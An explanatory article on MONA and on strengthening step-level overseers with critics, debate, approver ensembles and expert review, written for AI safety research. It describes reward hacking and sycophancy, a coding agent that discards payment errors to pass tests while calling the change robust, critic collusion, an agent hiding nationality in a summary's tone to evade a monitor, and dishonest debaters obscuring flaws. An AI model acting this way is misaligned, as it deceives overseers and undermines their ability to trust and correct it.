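# Strengthening step-level overseers with critiques, debate, approver ensembles and expert review

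## Training agents one approved step at a time, and what that leaves open

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system, called the agent, by scoring its actions, such as playing a move, answering a user or editing a file. The score is called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In chess, the rules determine the reward. No comparable rules exist for writing good software or giving sound advice, so a person or another AI model, called the overseer, has to judge the work and assign the reward.

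Chatbots get much of their manner from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes RLHF as a process in which people rate a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. An agent that books a trip or repairs a program has a longer task with many steps. A step is one unit of behaviour (a message, a code change, a command) that the overseer scores before the next begins, and an episode is the whole run from assignment to finish.

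One proposal for controlling such agents is to reward each step only for the overseer's approval of it, never for its later results. This removes the reward for schemes that need several steps, but an agent can still be rewarded for a single step that looks better to the overseer than it is.

### What training over whole episodes rewards

Ordinary RL pushes the agent towards a high return, which is the sum of the present reward and all later ones. For the first step of an episode the quantity to maximize is

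r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and so on to the last step. Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Because later rewards stand in the sum, a success at the end makes the early steps that prepared it more likely next time. This is how an agent learns to give up a knight now for a win thirty moves on, and nobody has to explain the sacrifice to it.

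On long tasks, developers often have only one reward, given at the end. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes how that signal gets sparser and noisier per step as the task lengthens, and how researchers have turned to scoring the steps themselves. There is also a safety reason to score steps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that rewarding only the final state leaves the steps before it unconstrained, and agents find shortcuts there. For example, an agent might call a search tool because the task requires it, then ignore the results and guess.

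Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds in *MONA*. In single-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high return by following an undesired strategy, and at least two of its steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return.

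One test task allows both multi-step and single-step reward hacking. The agent first writes tests for a program and earns a reward if the tests are correct. Then it writes the program and earns a reward for passing them. It can write tests that are correct but trivially easy, then a program that handles only the trivial case. This hack takes both steps, because the easy tests give no advantage until the agent writes the incomplete program, and that program would fail decent tests. The agent can also write decent tests and cheat only in the second step, with a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output.

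Farquhar and colleagues worry more about multi-step hacks than single-step ones. An early step can undermine whatever judges the later ones, and a long chain of steps can lead the agent into situations no human has seen. Scoring every step doesn't prevent this by itself, because if the algorithm still adds up the scores, the agent gains from a first step that makes later scores easy to earn.

### What MONA changes

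MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, stops adding them up. Its objective is

r(s, a) = instant reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where s is the situation the agent is in and a is the action it proposes. In every situation, training pushes the agent towards the action with the highest r(s, a) and passes no later reward back. In terms of the earlier sum, γ is zero. The instant reward is whatever the task pays on the spot. David Lindner, one of the method's designers, told Daniel Filan in a 2025 interview for the AXRP podcast that for intermediate steps this will often be nothing, which leaves the approval to do most of the work. The approval is the overseer's forecast, made before anyone has seen the outcome, of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task.

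The agent optimizes only the approval for its next step, but the overseer can base that approval on long-term consequences. An overseer who knows that thorough tests pay off later can reward them now, and the agent will learn to write them. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results, both of which assume that the approval contains no mistakes. First, if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), then an agent that always takes the step with the highest approval follows a best policy too. Second, if the approval equals the expected future reward with some expert in charge from the next step on, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because in each situation it picks the action that would be best if the expert then took over, and the expert's own choice is always among the options.

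The safety argument is a theorem about incentives, based on a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it influences. Arrows run from the agent's action to the situation it produces, and from there to the reward for this step and to later situations and their rewards. The agent has an incentive to control a thing if some path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the choice of that action. Under ordinary RL every later reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all later situations and rewards. Under MONA only the present instant reward and the present approval count. Paths through later situations lead only to rewards that don't count towards this choice, so the agent has no incentive to control those situations or rewards.

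Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for instance by making a human rater think that the action will turn out well.

The theorem assumes that the overseer scores each step by forecasting its results. If the overseer instead waits to see what happens, the approval depends on later outcomes, and Farquhar and colleagues saw multi-step hacking return when they computed the approval from played-out episodes. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, and doesn't guarantee how the trained agent will behave. The first step of a multi-step hack may happen to look good on its own, and the agent can then stumble into the rest. The model may also pursue goals it picked up elsewhere in its training.

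MONA can also make it harder for an agent to learn good steps, because an overseer who cannot see why a step is good will not reward it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that looked like a blunder and turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning that move. Farquhar and colleagues meant the method for later agents whose plans people can no longer follow, where giving up some brilliant moves might be worth it. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

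### Why the highest approval is a biased choice

What can still go wrong within one step is easiest to see by splitting the approval in two:

approval(a) = value(a) + error(a)

The value is the score the overseer would give if it fully understood the action. The error is how much the overseer's misunderstanding raises or lowers that score. In an example with invented numbers, a customer reports two invoices with wrong totals, the cause is a faulty rounding rule, and a coding agent has three candidate repairs.

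| Proposed action | Value | Error | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the rounding rule everywhere, in a sprawling change that is hard to follow | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Correct the rule on the invoice page only | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Make the two reported invoices come out right, with a confident explanation | 0.3 | +0.4 | 0.7 |

This overseer is right on average, since the three errors add up to zero, but training still favours the worst action. The third repair beats the first because its advantage in error (0.7) is larger than its disadvantage in value (0.5). A bad action wins whenever this condition holds. The first row is a small example of the AlphaGo problem, where good work loses points because it is hard to understand. Errors in both directions do damage, but the agent ends up learning the actions that the overseer overrates.

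Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, showed that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect it to be worth less than estimated. This happens even when the individual estimates are unbiased, because the selection itself creates the bias. The effect grows with the number of options. According to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, when options are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest estimate is too high by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about two with thirty.

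These figures do not predict how RL would turn out. In training, the overseer scores similar actions repeatedly, so lapses of attention raise an action's score sometimes and lower it at other times, and mostly average out. Recurring errors instead affect what the agent learns. If confident explanations earn extra approval every time, the agent will produce more of them, and its later proposals will cluster where the overseer is reliably wrong. Thirty options is also very few by the standards of RL.

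Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which in simple cases means pulling each one towards a typical value. This is of limited help in training an agent, because if every score shrinks in the same proportion, their ranking doesn't change and the agent learns the same action. The correction changes what the agent learns only if the overseer can tell which scores are less reliable and shrink those more.

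### Flattery, and errors in the forecast

Approval gaming, also called single-step reward hacking, means earning high approval for a step that the overseer would reject if the overseer understood it. A common example is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. A user states a mistaken belief and asks the chatbot about it. The honest answer has the higher value, but the user rates the answer that agrees above its true value because the user holds the mistaken belief. *MONA* lists sycophancy among the problems that its method cannot solve, because each reply is a single step and the agent needs no later reward to benefit from flattery.

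Lindner told Filan that RLHF as companies usually practise it is "kind of MONA already", since it typically optimizes single responses. Sycophantic chatbots therefore give a fair idea of what happens when training takes one step at a time and the overseer has a consistent weakness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a weakness besides a liking for flattery. Tired or unmotivated raters may fall back on assuming that longer is better, which training then exploits. The paper also warns that new biases may become important as the work gets harder to judge.

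The idea of training on approval predates these problems with chatbots. Farquhar and colleagues trace MONA's training target to Paul Christiano, who proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. In a later restatement, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action that a human operator would consider good "upon reflection". This definition excludes overseer error, which is the gap between the score an overseer actually gives and the one they would give on reflection. MONA has to train on the actual score, whether the overseer takes ten seconds or a week to give it.

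The gap can also allow multi-step hacking to return. Filan raised this with Lindner, following an argument that Richard Ngo made against myopic training in 2020. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves it because they correctly foresee that the book will sell but fail to notice that it will be propaganda. The agent has then earned its reward in a single step for starting a bad multi-step plan. Filan saw the danger in an overseer who foresees the good-looking result but misses how it comes about. An overseer who cannot foresee the success gives no credit for it, and one who sees the whole plan objects.

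Lindner accepted the logic but thought the combination rare, because people who can predict an outcome that well will usually also see how it would come about. He made an exception for prediction markets, where some traders may spot that a trick will pay off and bid on that basis without telling anyone it is a trick. Neither of them had data on how often the combination occurs. The question matters for any attempt to help the overseer, because help that improves the forecast of results without improving the understanding of means could move the overseer from the safe side into the middle zone.

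### The case for helping the overseer

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that MONA is "not a silver bullet" and that developers should combine it with scalable oversight, meaning methods that help an overseer judge work they could not judge alone. Critiques, debates, additional approvers and expert review can all serve that purpose. DeepMind's safety plan calls these methods amplified oversight and sets a demanding target for them. The feedback should be as good as a human would give if they understood all of the system's reasons and could reflect without limit, which is an error of zero in the terms used above.

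The argument for this division of labour is that one step is easier to judge than ten. An agent has fewer ways to fool an overseer in a single step and can do less harm. Farquhar and colleagues call the argument pragmatic, and it holds only if designers keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. In Lindner's example, an agent on a research task works for an hour before someone checks its approach, whereas ordinary training might let it run for a day and grade the result. Better oversight would allow longer steps, which let the agent do more but also give it more opportunities to hide things. A developer who uses every improvement in oversight to lengthen the steps may therefore end up with as much approval gaming as before.

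*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small independent follow-up, also suggests that the main engineering problem is now to build approval models that have enough foresight without again allowing reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues recommended scalable oversight methods to help with this, but they cautioned that every method proposed by then worked only up to a point, and they saw reasons to think that this may be unavoidable.

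## How the four aids attach to one approval decision

A shop's software imports payments from its bank every night. The bank has begun writing some amounts with a comma where the program expects a decimal point. The program raises an error and stops when it reaches one of these rows, so an automatic test that runs a sample import now fails. A coding agent assigned to fix this proposes four lines that catch the error and discard it, so that the import skips the row and continues. The test then passes because it checks only that the import reaches the end of the file, but the shop loses track of every payment whose amount has a comma. The agent describes the change as making the import robust against malformed rows.

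The shop is fictional, but developers do worry about repairs of this kind. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, warn against coding agents that learn to pass tests at all costs. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the rating.)

### The overseer alone

An unaided overseer reads the task, the change and the description, then forecasts how useful the change will be for the rest of the job. Suppose it scores this change 0.7 out of 1 because the change is short and the description sounds sensible. A rival candidate makes the program accept both ways of writing an amount, but it gets 0.6 because it touches three files and takes longer to follow. Training therefore reinforces the four-line change, even though it loses payments.

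Much of the risk comes from the agent's own description of its action. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it. They think this does not weaken the case for MONA, but warn that it can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

The passing test also needs care, because MONA adds an instant reward to the approval. Suppose the instant reward for a passing test is 1. An agent that discards the error then receives at least 1 in total, even if the approval is zero. An agent that finds no proper repair and honestly reports this receives no instant reward and at most 1 in approval. Even an overseer who understood everything could not give the honest report a higher total. Farquhar and colleagues also permit a single score that covers both parts. The scores below use this option, which suits this case better because the overseer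 learns that the test passes and decides how much that is worth.

### Adding a critic

A critic is a model that reads a proposed step and writes objections to it. Here it reads the task, the change and the surrounding code, then writes a short objection that the third line discards every conversion error, a payment of 19,50 in the sample file never reaches the accounts, and the test doesn't count rows. The critic gives no score. The overseer reads the objection, checks the line and lowers the approval from 0.7 to 0.2.

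This works because checking a stated flaw takes less skill and time than finding it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long. A lawyer would need a very long time to verify all of it, but could quickly judge a few lines that a second AI had picked out.

A critic will usually find an objection to a good change too. It objects to the three-file repair because "1,234" might mean one thousand two hundred and thirty-four, which the new code would read as 1.234. The bank's documentation shows that the bank never uses a thousands separator, but an overseer who hasn't read it lowers the approval from 0.6 to 0.1, so the bad change again gets the higher approval.

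Developers have to train the critic, and the choice of reward matters. DeepMind's safety plan describes researchers who trained a model to imitate human-written critiques, and others who used RLHF to train critics to catch bugs in model-written code. A third option is to reward the critic whenever the overseer lowers the score, but this also rewards the objection about thousands.

They must also decide which model plays the critic. A copy of the agent has the same knowledge as the agent and improves as the agent improves, but it might withhold criticism of the agent's faults, a risk called collusion in the plan. An older model that developers already trust is less likely to collude but may miss more faults.

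### Adding a debate

A debate adds a defender, who answers the critic's objections to the change. Each may speak again, and then the overseer judges the exchange and gives its approval score. For the three-file repair, the defender quotes the bank's documentation and the score returns to 0.6. For the discarded error, the defender can argue only that an import should skip malformed rows. The critic replies that the row is a valid payment in the bank's new format, and the score stays at 0.2. In this example the debate mostly protects the good change, since the critic alone had already exposed the bad one. Whether the honest side can win such debates in general is a hard theoretical problem.

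Each debater's reward depends on which of them the judge believes, so neither has to be fair. In the version Brown-Cohen and Kenton built, a model called Alice proposes a solution, a model called Bob attacks it, and a third model judges whether Alice was right. That verdict is the training reward. Even if Bob lies, Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider the debate to be working correctly, because they care only about the quality of Alice's first answer. After training, they keep that answer and discard the rest of the debate. People write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the design, but they don't rate the answers.

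Combining this with MONA causes a problem if the agent defends its own proposal. The proposal earns its reward only after the defence, so training favours changes that the agent can later persuade the judge to accept. Training then optimises two moves together for one reward, which MONA is designed to prevent. A designer can give the defence to a separate model, or treat the whole exchange as one step and keep it short. With a separate defender, the agent no longer makes both moves, but it can still learn to propose changes that the defender argues for well.

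### Several approvers, and sometimes an expert

An approver ensemble replaces the single judge with several models, each of which reads the change and the debate without knowing the others' scores. Suppose five approvers give the discarded error scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, which average 0.3. A pessimistic rule would give a lower score because the approvers disagree. Their disagreement is also a sign that somebody should take a closer look.

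Developers can train approvers like any other reward model, to reproduce the ratings people gave to similar steps. They can also have a language model apply a set of written principles. Rewarding approvers for agreeing with one another would defeat the purpose of using several. Five approvers trained on ratings from the same people may share those people's preference for short changes, and then all five will agree on a score of 0.7. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* lists correlated errors among the conditions under which researchers have not yet tested MONA.

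One way to make the approvers differ is to give them different material. One approver might read only the code, not the agent's description. The DeepMind plan mentions related precautions against collusion, such as paraphrasing the agent's output and cutting irrelevant information before a judge reads it. It also discusses mixing human and AI ratings, either by having both rate everything and combining the results or by using a rule to decide who rates what.

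The most expensive aid is an expert, in this case an engineer who knows the payment system. The engineer spends twenty minutes with the code, follows the amount from the bank's file to the accounts, and gives the change a score of 0.05. The engineer is not trained with a reward. The engineer's score replaces the approvers' score for this step. Developers can also add it to the approvers' training data, so that one review affects later steps too.

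The design needs a rule for when to call the engineer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes that cheap judges seek further guidance when they are unsure, which requires them to recognize what they don't know. Under such a rule, the lone score of 0.7 would trigger a review, but five confident scores of 0.7 would not. The design therefore also needs reviews that happen however confident the judges are, such as reviews of a random sample of steps or of every change to code that handles money. How much a given number of reviews can correct depends on how rare the bad steps are.

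In the combined design, the approvers take the debate as input, a rule merges their scores, and the expert can overrule the result. The agent still receives one number, and training pushes it towards whatever raises that number. This gives it an incentive to get past the whole system rather than a single overseer.

### Forecasts, never results

Under MONA, any of these helpers may rely on what they can foresee about the change, but not on its observed results. For example, the critic may read the bank's documentation and the history of earlier failures, but nobody may wait a week, count the missing payments and then score the change.

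The rule makes more sense when the agent can influence the measurement than it does in this case, where waiting would expose the fault. Suppose the shop judged repairs by the number of error reports in the following week. Discarding errors would score well, and better still if the agent had switched off some of the reporting in an earlier step. An approval based on the count would reward that earlier step, even though the training algorithm never adds up later rewards.

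Multi-step hacking returned in a similar way when Farquhar and colleagues computed approval from completed episodes. Their agent summarized loan applications, and a monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. A second model, which didn't change during training, decided on each loan from the summary alone. When the approval for a summary came from that decision, the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the second model decided accordingly. MONA therefore can't use several existing methods for scoring steps automatically, because they rely on what happens later in the task.

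The restriction also applies to how the aids are trained. If developers reward a critic whenever a failure it predicted later occurs in the shop, observed results influence the approval through the critic. Training the critic on faulty code from other projects avoids this. Approvers likewise have to learn from ratings, not from a record of which of the agent's changes caused trouble. An expert who reviews the change a month late needs a file that contains nothing from after the proposal.

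The rule is harder to apply to software, because a critic can run the code. For example, it might give the changed program a row with a comma and show that the payment disappears. Strictly, the rule forbids this, since the critic observes a consequence. But the reason for the rule applies less strongly here, because the critic picks the input and nobody plays out the rest of the agent's task. Allowing such short experiments seems sensible if the overseer treats them as evidence about the code, but risky if a run without errors starts to count as approval.

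An overseer can also base approval on an outcome it hasn't observed, by deciding in advance that whatever serves some target is good. Lindner described this to Filan as pulling the outcome signal forward. An approver who asks only whether the tests will pass does this, and so approves the discarded error. Lindner called it the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said he had no general answer.

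### Six ways to produce the approval

The boundary between forecast and result is gradual. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column applies each to the payment import.

| Source of the approval | What it would mean for the discarded error |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the job themselves after this step | Low approval, because they would first have to recover the lost payments |
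| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | Low approval if they notice the lost payments or see no clear benefit |
| The overseer delegates the prediction to a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | Depends on whether the forecaster reports how the good result comes about |
| The overseer finishes the job in a simulator or in reality, and the result sets the approval | High approval if they build on the change without noticing the fault and the final check misses it |
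| The agent finishes the job in a simulator, and the result sets the approval | High approval if the simulated check misses the lost payments |
| The agent finishes the job in reality, and the result sets the approval | The same as ordinary RL |

The safest method is also the most restrictive, since the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan before approving any part of it. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method will often be the right choice, because people can judge plans they couldn't devise or carry out. In DeepMind's example, a developer recognizes that a test covers an important special case, though they hadn't thought of writing it themselves.

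The fourth method involves the overseer in the hack. This blocks schemes that an overseer would almost never complete, but an agent can learn to nudge the overseer into completing one without realizing it. The fifth method has the advantage that the agent gains nothing from exploiting features of the real world that the simulator lacks, though even that advantage disappears if the simulator is perfect.

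Critics and debates fit the first two methods, where the overseer still makes the forecast and the aid supplies reasons. Approvers and experts who know more than the overseer belong to the third. A project can shift from the second method to the third without anyone deciding that it should, for instance when the overseer gets used to accepting the critic's conclusion. The DeepMind plan calls this over-reliance, where a rater who gets the answer with a persuasive explanation may end up always deferring to the AI.

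### Who has proposed which pairing

Among the proposals closest to MONA, the most ambitious would put more effort into each approval score. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could base approval on a tournament, a prediction market or an entire research project. Discussing AlphaGo's famous move with Filan, Lindner imagined a team of experts debating whether the move was good, and thought an agent might still learn it that way. Filan thought such a debate would be hard to arrange. He suggested a simpler experiment in which a Go program of good amateur strength supplies the approval and researchers see how far the trained agent surpasses it.

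Lindner also said he often imagines MONA with amplified oversight supplying the feedback. In his view, the length of a step would then depend on the aids. Developers would measure how well their oversight works over different periods and choose the longest step within which the agent could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm.

Christiano's older proposals strengthen the overseer almost without limit. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a man called Hugh rates the actions of an agent called Arthur. Hugh may hypothetically use powerful computers, many assistants, a very long time and hindsight, and Arthur may advise him. Hindsight would break MONA's rule. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* fits the rule better, because it defines the rating as what Hugh would say if someone asked him about the action *instead of* carrying it out, so there is no result to observe. Hugh can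 consult Arthur before he answers. That consultation is also an action, so Hugh oversees it with Arthur's help, and so on without end.

A rating defined in this way is a prediction of Hugh's answer. A model could therefore estimate most ratings while people supplied only a sample, as expert review does in the combined design. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* adds that the systems should reliably become more helpful as they become more capable, a requirement that applies to all four aids.

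*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers nearly all the parts: critiques, debates, mixed human and AI ratings, and judges that escalate difficult cases. A separate chapter presents myopic training with approval as complementary to amplified oversight. Better oversight helps people detect and penalize bad behaviour, and limits on optimization are meant to help when people fail to detect it. The paper doesn't specify how to combine the two. None of the other proposals applies all four aids to a single step either, so the order of the parts and the rules for calling the expert in the payment example are one possible arrangement.

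*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes close to attaching one of the aids, debate, to a single approval decision. Alice answers a mathematics problem in one turn, and a judge who has read an attack on the answer sets the reward for that turn. This amounts to debate-assisted approval of one step, though the task has no later steps for the judge to forecast.

### What it costs, and what can wait

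Lindner told Filan that producing the approval is the expensive part of MONA. The method saves some computing because it doesn't pass later rewards back, but Filan guessed that the feedback probably costs more than this saves. Lindner said the extra cost might be offset because agents in some experiments found good early steps more easily and then explored from there, so they needed less data.

A rough breakdown of the cost assumes that models do all the judging, a debate has four turns, there are five approvers, and an expert spends twenty minutes on one step in a hundred.

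| Arrangement | Model calls per step | Expert minutes per step |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 1 | 0 |
| Critic and overseer | 2 | 0 |
| Debate and overseer | 5 | 0 |
| Debate and five approvers | 9 | 0 |
| Debate, five approvers and expert | 9 | 0.2 |

For 100,000 scored steps, the full arrangement needs 900,000 model calls and about 333 hours of expert time, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. A human overseer who spent two minutes on every step would need ten times as long. Some calls cost more than others, since each debater has to read everything the others have written so far. If the overseer is a person, reading critiques and debates also takes human time, although a critique that identifies the faulty line may save more reading than it adds.

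Most of this extra work is needed only during training. The agent has to propose its repair quickly, but developers can score the proposal later because the score is used only to update the agent. Farquhar and colleagues say that their tournaments and research projects can be part of offline training even if they take far too long to use in real time. A team could collect a thousand proposed changes, have engineers study them for a month, and train the agent on the results.

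Stored scores go out of date, though, because training changes the agent and it starts to propose repairs that the engineers never saw. An approval model trained on their old scores has to extrapolate to these repairs. The slow aids can supply a careful starting point and periodic corrections, but the critic, the debaters and the approvers have to work on fresh proposals throughout training, or at least on enough of them to detect when the agent has found something new.

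## What theory says about debating a proposed action

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed supervising AI systems on hard questions by having two of them argue and a human judge the result. Similarly, a novice who cannot tell a good Go move from a bad one can watch two strong programs play the game out and count the score at the end.

In Irving and colleagues' debate game, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so neither agent gains by keeping quiet about the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The researchers don't claim to have proved this and treat it as an empirical question for each setting. If it holds, they hope that the best strategy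 for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

The running example is a choice of holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A complete comparison would cover beaches, summer temperatures and every reply to every point, forming a huge tree of arguments. The debate follows a single path through that tree. The judge can still learn about the rest of the tree from that path, because the agents chose the best point they had at each turn.

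### What perfect debaters could prove

To see how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H, which reads the question q and the debate and outputs yes or no. "Fast" means that H runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of q. In the table, ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every".

| What the judge reads | When Alice can win |
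|---|---|
| Her proposal x | ∃x H(q, x): some proposal satisfies the judge |
| Her proposal and Bob's critique y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): some proposal satisfies the judge whatever Bob replies |
| Her proposal, his critique and her rebuttal z | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z): for some proposal, she can answer every critique |

A proposal alone lets the judge settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Each further statement lets the judge settle more problems. If the debaters play perfectly and the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

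For example, Alice and Bob might debate how many primes there are below a number with 1,000 binary digits. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about 1,000 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that one number for primality, although nobody could check the whole range.

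Irving and colleagues offer the theorem only as an analogy. It assumes a judge who applies H without error and debaters who play perfectly with unlimited computing power. Alice must already know the count. Training would also have to find perfect play, and they knew of no theory showing that self-play reliably does so. They describe a possible cycle in which both agents become honest and forget how to expose lies, so one can then win by lying again.

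A later theorem, from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), concerns how much a judge must read to check a computation made of simple logic gates. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the pointer, the gate's value and its two inputs, which takes log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. These debaters also have unlimited computing power, so the theorem ignores the work of finding the faulty gate. For real debaters, finding the fault may be much harder than judging it.

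### The payment import as a tree

The coding agent from the payment example proposes four lines that discard conversion errors, and a defender claims that the change is good. The defender supports this with four sub-claims:

- The import now reaches the end of the file.
- Every valid payment still reaches the accounts.
- The rest of the program works as before.
- Later work can build on the change.

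The critic picks the second sub-claim as the weakest. The defender has to split it further, and one new sub-claim is that a row which raises an error is never a valid payment. The critic picks that one and points to the row with 19,50, which is valid in the bank's new format. The judge looks at the third line of the change, sees that it discards every conversion error, and rules against the defender.

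If every claim splits into four and the debate lasts five rounds, the full tree ends in 4⁵ = 1,024 small claims, and the judge checks one of them. A critic of a good change finds no false claim among them. The rules have to let one refuted sub-claim defeat the whole argument, however convincing the others were. Irving and colleagues note that judges may find this unintuitive and would then need explicit instructions.

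The defender can also mislead with sub-claims that are all true but don't show that the change is good. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), saw this tactic when they ran debates between people about physics problems. In each round, they added a question about which answer the stated claims support, so that the honest side could attack the inference itself.

One advantage of debating a fixed proposal is that the defender cannot replace it with something better once the criticism starts. In a toy game about handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues found that lying succeeded much less often when the liar had to name the false digit in advance.

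### Branches that end in a forecast

So far the debate has been about facts in the code and the bank's file. But approval under MONA is a forecast, and the fourth sub-claim, that later work can build on the change, depends partly on future events. The judge can inspect some of the relevant facts, such as whether the code records the rows it skips. Nobody can check at the time whether the bank will change its format again or whether the agent will add a row count in its next step, and under MONA, approval can't wait for the outcome.

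*AI safety via debate* extends the game to agents that act in the world by holding one debate per action, but it doesn't work out how to debate an action's consequences. Its halving method can check a long simulation if each state fully determines the next. Alice states the situation at the end and at the midpoint, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. The method fails when the simulation involves chance, because Alice can choose lucky events. Ten independent events that each have a 30% chance of happening are individually plausible, but the chance of all ten happening is only about six in a million. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

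*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) solves part of this problem. Alice states a probability for each event, and both debaters contribute to a random number that decides whether it happens in the debate, so she can't choose the outcome. If Bob thinks a probability is wrong, the judge checks it by drawing fresh samples. That works when the event is "an engineer would call this code safe", because the judge can ask many engineers. But the judge can't sample next year's bank formats, only people's opinions about them.

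This means that a debate about an action can at best lead the judge to the forecast that careful people would make after considering every relevant reason. That forecast is close to the *value* of an action as defined earlier, the score that an overseer would give with full understanding. Debate can therefore reduce errors from misunderstanding the code, but it cannot correct a forecast that everyone would get wrong even after careful thought.

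Uncertainty also complicates the scoring. Suppose the honest probability of some claim is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever was closer to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which debaters score highest on average by stating what they believe. But such a rule needs an answer to score against, and for a prediction about the rest of the job, that answer arrives too late, so debaters would have to be scored against somebody's considered judgement instead.

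Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. In the payment case, the defender might concede that the bank's plans are unknown and argue that the repair is worth having either way. The reward needs some balance, since the debate is useless if saying that nobody can know always wins.

### A critique, a rebuttal or a rival action

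With a one-sided critique, the judge has to tell sound objections from unsound ones without help. If the judge can't, the condition ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) may fail for a good change, because some objection will always seem to defeat it. A rebuttal helps when an objection is hard to assess but easy to answer, like the one about thousands separators that the bank's documentation resolved. But the defender then speaks last, so a false rebuttal succeeds if the judge can't check it. More turns help only if each one leaves the judge with something simpler to decide.

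In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues give Alice a reward of r, the share of the judge's votes that favour her, and give Bob, the critic, 1 − r, so Bob gains by attacking even a correct solution. In the original debate game, both agents choose their answers freely and may give the same one. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage because neither agent is forced to lie.

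A full debate between two actions is closer to that original game. Alice proposes discarding the error, Bob proposes the three-file repair, and the judge decides which is better. If the judge can rank any two actions correctly, perfect debaters need only two statements to find the best action, since Bob can beat any weaker proposal by naming a better one. Comparing actions also means the judge doesn't have to predict some things, such as whether the bank will change its format again, if they would affect both actions equally.

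The weakness is that a comparison only ranks the two actions, so one will win even if both are bad repairs. A designer could guard against this by always including "change nothing and report the problem" as a competing option. The arrangement also needs a second proposal at every step, and whoever speaks second gains an advantage by knowing the first answer. To address this, Irving and colleagues suggest having both sides answer simultaneously, or running two debates and reversing the order in the second.

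### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number from cryptography with 2,048 binary digits. A fast test shows that it is a product of smaller numbers, but finding those factors is intractable. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and splits this into the sub-claims that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one sub-claim is false but not which. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges, and nearly every range the judge checks will contain no factor.

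They don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. But the method is general. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of the two is false, and an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can only guess which. The debater can split both assertions again in the same way. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 assertions is false.

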